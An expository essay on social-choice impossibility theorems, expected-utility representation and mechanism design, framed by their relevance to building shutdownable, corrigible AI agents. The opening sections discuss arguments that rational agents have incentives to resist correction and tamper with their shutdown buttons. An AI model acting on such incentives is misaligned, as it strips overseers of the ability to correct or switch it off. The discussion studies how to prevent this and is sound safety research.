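# How impossibility and representation theorems bear on AI safety designs

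## What impossibility and representation theorems say

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no object satisfies every condition on a given list. A representation theorem is a proof that a certain formula describes any preferences that obey certain axioms. Economists, mathematicians and philosophers proved the best-known examples of both in the twentieth century, while studying elections, markets and rational choice. AI safety researchers have since applied them to the question of whether anyone can build a highly capable AI agent that lets people switch it off and correct it.

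The literature often uses two words for such agents. "Corrigible" is the more demanding, and *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives its usual definition. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least to report the fault, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

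A shutdownable agent shuts down when told to and does not try to prevent or cause the instruction. An agent that obeyed its own shutdown button but wrote successor programs that ignored theirs would be shutdownable but not corrigible. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) gives MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, as an easy case, since it presumably does not know that people could turn it off and has no way to stop them. The problem is harder for agents that know about the off-switch and could disable it. Thornley also wants these agents to be useful, meaning that they pursue their goals competently when they have not been told to shut down, because developers who had to choose between a shutdownable agent and a useful one might well choose the useful one.

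Soares and colleagues, building on earlier writers, argued that almost any rational agent has an incentive to preserve its goals and so to resist correction. Theorems entered the debate because they took their definition of "rational" from a representation theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If every capable agent must fit that definition, capable agents may resist correction whatever their engineers intended.

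### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A voting rule takes each voter's ranking of the options and returns a winner. Voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting rankings they do not hold. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, gives an example with three voters and three candidates, a, b and c. The candidate with the most first places wins, and ties go to the candidate earlier in the alphabet. Voter 1 puts a first and voter 2 puts b first. Voter 3 likes c best, then b, then a. If she votes honestly, the three candidates tie and a wins, which is her worst result. If she pretends that b is her favourite, b wins.

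It would be natural to blame the particular rule, or the clumsy tie-break. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, working independently in the 1970s, proved that the trouble is general. Call a rule strategy-proof if no participant ever gains by misreporting preferences. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem then runs as follows: if at least three outcomes can win, if voters may hold any ranking whatever, and if the rule always picks a single winner without using chance, then every strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship. One fixed voter gets her favourite no matter how the others vote. (A dictatorship is strategy-proof for a dull reason. The dictator has no cause to lie, and nobody else's ballot matters.)

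Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived this from a broader result about any procedure in which the participants' moves determine the outcome without chance. Only a trivial procedure can guarantee that every participant has a dominant strategy, whatever their preferences. A dominant strategy is a move that does at least as well as any other, regardless of what the other participants do. The result covers more than rankings, so replacing them with marks out of ten, for instance, does not help.

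A sketch of the proof for two voters, Ann and Bob, shows how the premises are used. For any fixed ballot of Ann's, Bob's menu is the set of outcomes he could bring about by varying his own ballot. A strategy-proof rule must give Bob his favourite outcome on the menu, since otherwise he would gain by submitting a ballot that produces it. One can also show that the menu depends only on Ann's top choice, and that an outcome both voters put first always wins.

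Now suppose that Ann puts x first and that this leaves Bob a menu containing x and y but not z. Let Ann's full ranking be x, z, y, and let Bob's be z, y, x. Bob gets y, which is the best item on his menu and the worst outcome for Ann. If Ann had claimed that z was her favourite, both ballots would have ranked z first and z would have won, which she prefers to y. So a strategy-proof rule cannot produce such a menu. Bob's menu must contain either Ann's favourite alone or every outcome that can win, and a similar argument shows that it cannot switch between these two as Ann changes her ballot. Ann is therefore the dictator if the menu always contains only her favourite, and Bob is the dictator if it always contains every outcome that can win.

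The argument requires a third outcome, z, and Ann must be free to hold the ranking x, z, y. With only two outcomes the argument fails, and ordinary majority voting is strategy-proof. Ruling out some rankings can also block the argument, which is why median voting, a rule for options that lie along a line, is strategy-proof without a dictator.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The second theorem concerns a single agent choosing under risk. A lottery, in this literature, is a probability distribution over outcomes. To compute a lottery's expected utility, assign each outcome *o* a number *u(o)*, multiply each number by the outcome's probability, and add up:

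EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries obey four axioms if and only if there is some function *u* such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out with several of the examples below, are these:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. An investor comparing two similar portfolios can probably manage this, but someone comparing a world where two more people can read with a world where two more people live to sixty may have no answer.
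- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. A buyer who compares one pair of cars on speed, the next pair on safety and the last pair on looks can easily violate it.
- Independence: when two lotteries share a component, that component makes no difference to which of them the agent prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin flip between tea and nothing to a coin flip between coffee and nothing.
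- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. People who cross a road to pick up a $10 bill accept a minuscule chance of death for a modest gain, which suggests that even death does not lie infinitely far down their scale.

The encyclopedia's holiday example derives utilities for a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff in the lottery between those two that the traveller likes exactly as much as Bangkok. Continuity guarantees that such a lottery exists. If it gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. Independence then permits swapping Bangkok for that lottery wherever Bangkok appears as a prize, so every gamble over the three cities is equivalent to a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam.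 Completeness and transitivity put all these gambles in a single order. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, and a scale from 1 to 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and describe the same preferences.

People do not reliably satisfy the axioms. The French economist Maurice Allais produced the standard counterexample to independence in 1953. The encyclopedia gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, option A pays $2,400 whichever ticket comes up, while option B pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people choose A. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many people then prefer B. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires 0.34*u*($2,400) to be greater than 0.33*u*($2,500) + 0.01*u*($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. A fair number of the people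 who choose this way stand by their choices when someone points out the conflict, and decision theorists still disagree about whether the people or the axiom is at fault.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable *u* exists, but it does not imply that the agent stores or calculates its values. It also does not restrict what the agent wants. For example, a function that gives its highest value to being switched off is as consistent with the axioms as any other.

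### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness will matter more than the other axioms for the design of shutdownable agents. An agent can lack a preference between two options, X and Y, in two ways, and completeness allows only the first. The agent may be indifferent, which means that it likes each at least as much as the other. Or it may have a preferential gap, which Thornley defines as neither liking X at least as much as Y nor liking Y at least as much as X.

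We can tell indifference from a preferential gap by sweetening one option, which means making it slightly better in some respect the agent cares about and changing nothing else. Someone indifferent between two $10 bills will prefer one of them if a penny is taped to it. In the comparison between literacy and long life, suppose the person who had no answer learns that the two new readers would each get a free dictionary as well. This improves the first option, but the person most likely still has no preference between the two. If so, the lack of preference was a preferential gap.

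*The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) argues that the test reveals incompleteness only if one already assumes that preferences are transitive. Gustafsson gives an example in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A coffee drinker who cares only about taste cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. The drinker is therefore indifferent between one lump and two, and improving the one-lump cup to three lumps still produces no preference over the two-lump cup. The test gives the same result as it would for a preferential gap, but this drinker has an attitude to every pair of cups and has violated transitivity instead. The worry is milder for an engineer choosing what preferences to train into an agent, since the engineer can aim for transitivity. But someone trying to infer an existing system's preferences from its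 choices cannot tell from this test alone whether those preferences are incomplete or intransitive.

An agent with a gap in its preferences can still choose by picking arbitrarily. Some economists equate preference with choice, which makes completeness automatic because the agent always ends up choosing something. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat preference as a judgment that explains choice, so the judgment can be missing even when the agent chooses.

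### Premises and escapes

A voting rule that meets all of Gibbard and Satterthwaite's conditions is a dictatorship, and an agent whose preferences obey all four axioms maximizes expected utility. Each theorem applies only to designs that meet all of its premises. Failing a premise does not by itself make a design good, because a voting rule with restricted ballots may still reward lying, and an agent with incomplete preferences may still resist shutdown for some other reason.

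Some theorems show that an agent meeting a list of conditions will tamper with its shutdown button. Thornley concludes that, to be sure an agent will leave the button alone, we must be sure that it violates at least one of those conditions. It therefore makes sense to ask of each condition whether engineers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. In a quick first pass, Thornley found no condition for which both answers were a clear yes.

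The premises on such lists come in three sorts, and avoiding each sort has different drawbacks. The first sort sets the theorem's domain, the set of preferences or situations it has to cover. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers every possible ranking. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem covers every lottery that one can mix from the outcomes, including many that nobody will ever offer. Narrowing a domain does no harm if the excluded cases never come up, but may do a lot if they do.

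Other premises state what the designer demands. Strategy-proofness is a severe demand, since it requires honest voting to be a voter's best policy whatever ballots the others cast. A designer might settle for a rule under which honesty is the best policy on average, or for one that uses chance. The axioms for a single agent also state what the designer demands, but an AI engineer has some influence over the agent's preferences, an advantage that an election official lacks with voters. Thornley calls the study of which preferences artificial agents should have, and how to instil them, "constructive decision theory".

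The remaining premises, which authors often leave unstated, connect the formal terms to real things. The voting theorem shows that a profitable lie exists in some situation, but a voter still has to find it. Conitzer and Walsh describe research on voting rules that make this search computationally hard. For instant-runoff voting, where the weakest candidate drops out each round, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. For theorems about preferences, whether someone violates an axiom can depend on what counts as an outcome. If winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is a different outcome from simply winning nothing, Allais's subjects never violated independence. Gustafsson warns against drawing such distinctions too freely, because if outcomes can be distinguished without limit, any sequence of choices is compatible with the axioms.

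The word "preference" also needs care when the agent is a machine. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. A finite system could then have complete preferences over a vast number of options, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. It is enough for Thornley that an agent acts as if it wants things, as MuZero acts as if it wants to checkmate its opponent. Only experiments can show whether a trained network's choices are regular enough to support even that description.

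## Restricting preferences: median voting and payments

In many real decisions, people never hold most of the rankings that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers, so a designer can settle for a rule that works for the preferences people actually have. Economists have mainly done this in two ways. They have studied decisions where the options lie along a line and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. They have also let people pay and be paid, assuming that money matters to them in a particularly simple way.

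### Single-peaked preferences

Many committees vote on a single quantity, such as a tax rate or the price of a product. The economist Duncan Black argued in 1948 that preferences over such a quantity are usually single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be ordered along a line so that each person has one favourite, the peak, and, of any two options on the same side of it, prefers whichever is nearer the peak. People may rank options on opposite sides of their peak either way. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%. It would be odd for him to rank 70% second and 40% third.

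When *m* options are arranged in a fixed order along a line, only 2^(*m*−1) of the *m*! possible rankings are single-peaked. For five options that is 16 out of 120, and for ten it is 512 out of about 3.6 million.

Suppose five people who share an office must agree on a temperature. Their ideals are 18, 19, 20, 23 and 26 degrees. Each person reports a number, and the thermostat is set to the median, which is 20 if everyone is honest. The two people who want it warmer cannot gain by lying. If either reports 20 or more, the median stays at 20, and if either reports less, the median falls (a report of 10, for instance, makes it 19). Similarly, the two people who want it cooler can only leave the median where it is or raise it. The person who wants 20 already has it.

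Taking the mean would give 21.2 degrees, but with the mean a person can gain by lying. The other four numbers add up to 80, so the person who wants 26 can report 50, which brings the total to 130 and the mean to 26. Colleagues who expect this will exaggerate too, and soon it will be hard to tell from the reports what anyone wants.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to the median rule because single-peakedness can rule out the ranking used in the two-voter proof, in which Ann puts x first, z second and y last. If y lies between x and z on the line, that ranking puts the middle option last, which no single-peaked ranking does. Bob's menu can then cover just part of the line, and neither voter has to be a dictator.

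Black was mainly interested in majority voting, and showed that with an odd number of voters, the median peak beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. In the office, 20 beats 23 because three of the five people have ideals of 20 or below. An option that beats all others is called a Condorcet winner. If preferences are not single-peaked, there may be no Condorcet winner. For example, if three voters rank the options a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

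### Moulin's theorem

The median is not the only strategy-proof rule for single-peaked preferences. The lowest report would do as well, for example. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found all the rules that also satisfy two modest conditions. The rule must be anonymous, so that it makes no difference who cast which ballot, and it must be efficient, so that it never picks an option when everyone would prefer some other. For *n* people with peaks p₁, …, pₙ, the rules that qualify are exactly those of the form

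f = median(p₁, …, pₙ, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁)

where the α's are numbers that the designer fixes in advance. Economists often call them the ballots of phantom voters. Moulin considered only rules that depend on nothing but people's peaks, but this turns out to cost nothing: Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, showed that every efficient, strategy-proof rule on this domain has that property.

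The designer has a fair amount of freedom in placing the phantoms. The office has five people and therefore four phantoms. Putting two at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median. Putting all four at 19 degrees makes 19 the default, which changes only if all five people want it warmer or all five want it cooler. If the thermostat runs from 15 to 30 and the phantoms are at 18, 21, 24 and 27, the result is 21, which is close to the mean, but the person who wants 26 can no longer move it by exaggerating. Elkind and colleagues describe evenly spaced phantoms as a way to approximate an average, and report that these rules resist lies by groups as well as by individuals.

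The rules don't account for how strongly people feel. On a line, the ordinary median minimizes the total distance between the outcome and people's ideals, but the outcome may be far from an outlier's ideal. In the office example, the median leaves one person six degrees from her ideal, whereas 22 degrees would leave nobody more than four degrees away. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Euclidean and Manhattan Space* (Walsh, 2020) cites a proof that no strategy-proof rule without chance can guarantee that the largest distance between the outcome and anyone's ideal will be less than twice the smallest achievable.

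An equally narrow restriction on preferences can help much less. Preferences are the reverse of single-peaked when, for example, residents vote on where along a road to put a polluting factory and each wants it far from home. Elkind and colleagues report that every strategy-proof rule for such preferences chooses between at most two sites, the ends of the road.

### Medians in several dimensions

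Moulin left decisions with two dimensions as an open problem. Suppose each person has an ideal point in a plane and prefers outcomes nearer to it in straight-line distance. The obvious extension, taking the median of each coordinate separately, is strategy-proof. According to a 1992 result that Walsh reports, it is also the only rule that is anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof for an odd number of people in the plane. For an even number of people in the plane, or any number in three or more dimensions, no rule has all three properties.

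*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how taking the median of each coordinate can go wrong. Three people are dividing a budget among three projects, and each wants to spend everything on a different one, so their ideal points are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of each coordinate is 0, so the rule funds none of the projects. An equal split would be closer to all three ideals, at a distance of about 0.82 instead of 1.

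The equal split is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the ideals. Under this rule, a person can sometimes get a better outcome by lying about their ideal. In Walsh's example, four people have ideals at (0, 0), (0, 2), (12, 0) and (12, 2), and the geometric median is (6, 1). If the person at (12, 0) reports (12, 2) instead, the outcome moves to (12, 2), and her distance from it falls from about 6 to 2.

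El-Mhamdi and colleagues studied this question because engineers use the geometric median to combine model updates from many users, some of whom may be malicious. They proved that, in the worst case, there is no limit to the factor by which a user can get closer to her target by lying. When there are many users and their reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution, there is very probably a limit, but it is higher when users disagree mainly along a few dimensions.

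A designer who insists on strategy-proofness can at least know how much it could increase total distance. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, proved that for three or more people, in any number of dimensions, no anonymous strategy-proof rule has a better worst case for total distance than the coordinate-wise median. Gravin and Jia had earlier shown that this median's total distance never exceeds about 1.55 times the minimum.

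Majority voting also has problems when options differ along several dimensions, since there may be no option that beats all the others. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, recovered a weaker result, in which nothing can defeat the mean voter's favourite if a challenger needs 64% of the vote. The result holds under certain conditions on how preferences vary across the electorate.

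### Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

Median rules use very little information, and for some decisions the strength of people's feelings is the main thing a designer wants to know. Money offers a way to measure it. Economists call preferences quasilinear if they fit the formula

utility = v(decision) + money received

so that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person whatever the group decides and however rich she is. Her value *v* for a project is then simply the most she would pay to have it, or, if she opposes it, minus the most she would pay to stop it.

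Suppose three people are deciding on a public project. After subtracting each person's share of the cost, the project is worth 60 to the first, 30 to the second and −70 to the third. The total is 20, so building it is efficient. But if the decision depends only on the sum of the values people report, they have an incentive to exaggerate. The third person, for example, could stop the project by reporting −1,000.

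*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein 2023) applies the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule to projects of this kind. The rule adds a charge for changing the decision. The group builds if the reports sum to more than zero, and anyone whose report reverses the decision the others' reports would have produced pays the others' combined net loss from the reversal.

| Person | Net value | Sum of the others' reports | Payment | Gain after payment |
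|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | −40 | 40 | 20 |
| Second | 30 | −10 | 10 | 20 |
| Third | −70 | 90 | 0 | −70 |

Without the first person, the sum would be −40 and the project would fail, so she pays 40. The second pays 10 for the same reason. The third pays nothing because the project goes ahead with or without his report.

Each person does best by reporting honestly, because her report does not affect the price she faces. The first person can in effect buy the project for 40, and she wants to because it is worth 60 to her. Claiming that it is worth 500 would not change the price, and claiming less than 40 would lose her the project. The third person could block the project by reporting −90 or less, but he would then pay 90 to avoid a loss of 70.

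This protection holds only when people act alone. If the first two people both report 100, each faces reports from the others that already sum to 30, so neither changes the decision or pays anything. The same tactic would work even if the project cost the third person 95 and were a bad idea overall.

The rule also collects 50 in payments. If the group destroys that money, the three people's gains add up to −30, and they would have been better off without the project. Returning the money avoids this loss but gives people a reason to misreport their values. With an equal split, the third person gets about 16.7 if he reports truthfully. If he instead reports −89, which is just short of enough to block the project, the first two pay 59 and 29, and his third of the 88 is about 29.3.

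A rebate doesn't weaken the incentive to report truthfully if it does not depend on the recipient's own report. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012) describes rules that return part of the money this way, for example in auctions of several units, but returning all of it is difficult.

### The Green-Laffont and Roberts theorems

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that, for quasilinear preferences in general, no strategy-proof rule can always make the efficient decision and also have payments that sum to zero. A project with two people shows why. As *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) explains, classic results imply that every efficient, strategy-proof rule belongs to one family, the Groves rules. In these, each person receives the other's reported value if the project goes ahead, plus some amount that depends only on the other's report. Let S(x₁, x₂) be the sum of the two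 reports if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. The payments to the two people then add up to

S(x₁, x₂) + h₁(x₂) + h₂(x₁)

The designer may choose the functions h₁ and h₂ freely. For the total to be zero whatever people report, S must be the sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂. That would make S(4, 4) + S(−1, −1) equal to S(4, −1) + S(−1, 4). But the first sum is 8 + 0 = 8 and the second is 3 + 3 = 6, so no choice of h₁ and h₂ makes the total zero for every report.

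*Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2016) shows what a rule must therefore give up to balance the budget. Every strategy-proof, balanced rule that uses no chance and treats all options alike has at least one "sink", a person whose preferences play no part in the decision and who can collect what the others pay. If the first person in the example is the sink, the rule counts only 30 and −70 and rejects a project that is worth 20 to the group. Leaving out one person matters less in a large group, and the paper shows that the worst-case loss per person under the best such rule shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

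Kevin Roberts's theorem, also from 1979, concerns which decisions a designer can implement at all, even with no limit on payments. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, call it the counterpart of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem for quasilinear preferences. Suppose that there are at least three options, that each of them can win, and that people may attach any values whatever to them. Then every strategy-proof rule that does not use chance picks an option *a* that maximizes

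w₁v₁(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a) + k(a)

for some fixed weights *w*, none of them negative and not all zero, and some fixed bonus *k* for each option. The VCG rule has equal weights and no bonuses. A dictatorship puts all the weight on one person.

Payments thus let a designer choose among weighted sums instead of only among dictators. This is a large improvement, but it still excludes some rules a designer might want. For example, a rule that picks the option whose worst-off participant does best is not a weighted sum, so no scheme of payments makes it strategy-proof on this domain.

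Roberts's theorem can fail when preferences are restricted further. Mishra and Sen give an example with two people, three options and values between 0 and 1 in which a strategy-proof rule does not maximize any weighted sum. That rule favours some options over others, however. They proved that a strategy-proof rule that treats all options alike must maximize a weighted sum, even when values are bounded in this way.

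### When is a restriction justified?

A restriction on preferences is a factual claim about the participants, and a designer needs some reason to believe it. The nature of the decision may be reason enough, as when the group is choosing a temperature. Data can also help. Elkind and colleagues give a fast algorithm that takes a set of rankings and finds a line on which they are all single-peaked, if there is one. The rankings must come from a source other than the median rule, which collects only people's favourites and so can't show whether someone's preferences have two peaks.

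A designer may also be able to make the restriction on preferences hold, at least approximately, by changing the setting. For example, the designer can put one quantity to the vote at a time, or keep payments small relative to people's wealth so that quasilinearity is a reasonable approximation. Restricting the ballot is not enough, because a form with room for only one number limits what people can report without changing what they want.

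When a real preference falls outside the domain, the damage depends on the rule. Suppose the person in the office whose ideal is 23 degrees may use her electric heater only when the room is at 19 or below, so she prefers 19 to 20. She can benefit from lying by reporting 18, which moves the median to 19. But her four colleagues still have no reason to lie, because the median rule's guarantee holds for each person with single-peaked preferences, whatever the others want or report.

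Other guarantees depend on everyone's preferences at once. Elkind and colleagues prove that if a Condorcet winner always exists, a rule that picks it is strategy-proof, but their result covers only lies after which there is still a Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters rank the options a-b-c, b-c-a and c-b-a, so that b is the Condorcet winner. If the third voter reports c-a-b, she creates a cycle, and the designer needs a backup rule to choose a winner. If that rule picks c, she gets her favourite by lying. With a different backup rule, some voter could still gain by lying in another case, because the combined procedure has to produce a winner for every set of ballots and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem therefore applies to it.

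Cycles become less likely as preferences get closer to single-peaked. *Partial Single-Peakedness* describes simulations that Richard Niemi published in 1969, with three options and otherwise random rankings. Majority preferences formed a consistent order more often when a larger share of voters had single-peaked rankings.

The usual problem with payments is that the same sum of money matters more to some people than to others. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine a project that two rich people value at 100 each, because money means little to them, and that seriously harms 99 poor people who could offer only 1 each to stop it. Under the VCG rule, the group builds the project and the rich pay nothing. Lack of cash can also block a good project. If the first person in the earlier example has only 20 to spend, the most she can honestly offer is 20. The reports then sum to −20, the group does not build,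 and the third person pays 50 for changing the decision.

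## Using lotteries and weaker equilibrium concepts

When people may hold any ranking, a designer can still use a lottery, or accept a weaker guarantee than strategy-proofness by assuming more about how people behave. Economists call such an assumption a solution concept.

### Random dictatorship

A simple random rule is to put everyone's ballot in a hat, draw one, and elect whichever option it ranks first. Voters have no reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and in that case the voter does best by having ranked their real favourite first. Another rule is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. This is also strategy-proof, but it can reject an option that every voter ranks first. If everyone ranks x first, y second and z third, the draw leaves out x one time in three, and y wins.

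Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every strategy-proof random rule for ranked ballots is a mixture of rules that each either ignore all ballots but one or limit the outcome to a fixed pair of options. If there are at least three options and the rule never elects one that everyone ranks below some other, only random dictatorships remain, in which each voter has a fixed chance of becoming the dictator, whose first choice wins. According to Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, the second condition can be weakened to unanimity, which requires the rule to elect any option that all voters put first. If the rule must also treat voters alike, each voter must have an equal chance of becoming dictator.

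Lotteries therefore allow a rule to treat voters equally, which no dictatorship does, but they do not allow it to compromise. Suppose Ann ranks the options a, c, b and Bob ranks them b, c, a. Each assigns a utility of 1 to their favourite, 0.9 to c and 0 to their last choice. Drawing one of their ballots at random gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so both would rather have c for certain. Gibbard showed that a strategy-proof rule must be a plain dictatorship if it never leaves voters with a lottery they would all exchange for another.

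Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that, even when voters report their utilities as well as their rankings, random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof rules that always elect a unanimous favourite and never elect a unanimous last choice. Börgers and Smith (2014), in *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules*, adapted this theorem to their own model before looking for a compromise.

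Random dictatorship uses chance even when voters almost all agree. If 99 of 100 voters put x first and y last, and the remaining voter puts y first, y still wins one time in a hundred. Lederer studied rules that use chance less often but are strategy-proof only for voters with certain utilities. One such rule elects any option that at least 99 of the 100 voters put first, and otherwise draws a ballot at random and elects its first choice. Suppose 98 voters put x first, one puts z first, and the last voter ranks y, x, z with utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0. If she votes honestly, her expected utility is 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.696. If she puts x first, x wins for certain and she gets 0.7. If x were worth only 0.4 to her, she would do better by voting honestly, which would give her 0.402 rather than 0.4.

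More generally, a rule of this type that tolerates *k* dissenters is strategy-proof for voters who prefer their first choice to their second by at least *k* times as much as they prefer their second to their last. If a rule must also be strategy-proof for voters who are nearly indifferent between their top two options, and never elects an option that everyone ranks below some other, it cannot guarantee an option a chance of winning much higher than its share of first places. Lederer also proved that, with four or more options, no random rule can always elect the Condorcet winner, when there is one, and be strategy-proof for any set of utilities that meets some mild symmetry conditions.

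### Domains where chance adds nothing

A random dictatorship is a random choice among rules that were already available, because a designer could draw the dictator's name, announce it, and then hold the election with no further randomness. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, found a similar result when the number of voters is odd and their preferences always yield a Condorcet winner. Every strategy-proof random rule that lets each option win for certain under some preferences is then a mixture of dictatorships and the rule that elects the Condorcet winner. The researchers consider the Condorcet rule the most appealing of these, and it needs no lottery.

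We can see geometrically when this happens. A random rule can be described by listing the probability it gives each option for each set of ballots. Requiring that a particular voter not gain from a particular lie puts linear inequalities on these probabilities. The strategy-proof rules therefore form a solid with flat faces in a space of many dimensions, and every point in the solid is a mixture of its corners. If every corner is a deterministic rule, randomizing gives the designer only mixtures of deterministic strategy-proof rules.

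In other problems, some strategy-proof random rules are not mixtures of deterministic rules. *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship* (2023) shows this for assigning houses to people, one each, even with only three people. For rules that return a set of options instead of a single winner, *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) finds that randomization can create new strategy-proof rules when there are three options but not when there are more.

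### Placing a facility

Lotteries can achieve more when the designer knows how people evaluate gambles. In *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) considered people who live along a road where a facility, such as a library, will be built. Each person wants to minimize their distance to the facility, or their expected distance if the location is random. The designer wants to minimize the largest distance, and the best location for this is the midpoint between the two outermost homes rather than the median home.

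Suppose two people live at 0 and 1 on a line. Building at the midpoint of their reported locations means neither has to travel further than 1/2. But if the person at 1 reports 2 instead, the midpoint moves to 1, where she lives. A strategy-proof alternative is to build at the leftmost home, which makes the largest distance 1, twice the optimum.

No strategy-proof rule can guarantee a better ratio without using chance. Suppose such a rule builds at a point *y* when the reports are 0 and 1, and that *y* is at least 1/2 (if not, a mirror-image argument works). If the second person really lives at *y*, the rule must build strictly between 0 and *y* to do better than twice the optimum. But she could then report 1 and have the facility built at *y*, where she lives, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

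Procaccia and Tennenholtz's random rule places a facility at the leftmost home with probability 1/4, at the rightmost home with probability 1/4, and at the midpoint between them with probability 1/2.

| Facility at | Probability | Distance from 0 | Distance from 1 | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

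The expected largest distance is 3/4, which is 3/2 times the optimum. People no longer gain by exaggerating. If the person at 1 reports 2, the possible locations become 0, 1 and 2, and her expected distance is 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the same as before. Her loss when the rule picks the right-hand end cancels her gain when it picks the midpoint.

A ratio of 3/2 is also the best that any strategy-proof random rule can guarantee. Suppose two people live at 0 and 1. The facility's distances from them always add up to at least 1, so one of them, say the person at 1, has an expected distance of at least 1/2. Now let the reports be 0 and 2. The facility's expected distance from 1 must still be at least 1/2, because otherwise someone who lived at 1 would gain by reporting 2. But 1 is the midpoint of the new reports, and the largest distance is always 1 plus the facility's distance from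 the midpoint. The expected largest distance is therefore at least 3/2, while the optimum is 1.

The improvement holds only on average. Half the time, the random rule builds at one person's location and leaves the other a distance of 1 away, just as the leftmost rule does. The rule's strategy-proofness also depends on the assumption that each person's cost is the distance itself. If the cost to the person at 1 is instead the square of the distance, her expected cost is 0.375 when she reports honestly. If she reports 4/3, the possible locations are 0, 2/3 and 4/3, and her expected cost falls to about 0.333. A mixture of strategy-proof rules like the median would prevent this gain, because those rules work for all single-peaked preferences. The better ratio thus comes from restricting preferences as well as from using chance.

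### Bayesian equilibrium

Bayesian incentive compatibility is a weaker requirement than strategy-proofness. A mechanism meets it if honest reporting is each person's best policy on average, given her beliefs about other people's preferences and assuming that the others report honestly. Honest reporting is then a Bayesian equilibrium.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in the 1970s that this weaker requirement solves the payment problem that Green and Laffont had found. When preferences are quasilinear, a Bayesian mechanism can always make the efficient decision with payments that sum to zero. It pays each person according to the average effect of her report on the others, instead of its actual effect. This average depends only on her own report, so the others can fund her payment without distorting their own incentives.

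Suppose a seller owns an object that is worth *s* to him and *b* to a buyer. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It is efficient to trade whenever *b* is greater than *s*. The method then gives the following mechanism: both report their values, the object changes hands if the buyer's report is higher, and in every case the buyer pays the seller

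1/4 + (b² − s²)/2

with a negative figure meaning that the seller pays the buyer. Consider a buyer whose true value is 0.6. If she reports *r*, she gets the object with probability *r* and expects to pay *r*²/2 + 1/12. Her expected gain is therefore 0.6*r* − *r*²/2 − 1/12, which is highest when *r* is 0.6. Honesty gives her about 0.097, while reporting either 0.4 or 0.8 gives her about 0.077.

The mechanism is efficient and all the money stays with the two traders. But it works only if the buyer is unsure of the seller's value. If she learned it was 0.5, she could report 0.51 instead of 0.6, still get the object, and pay about 0.255 instead of 0.305.

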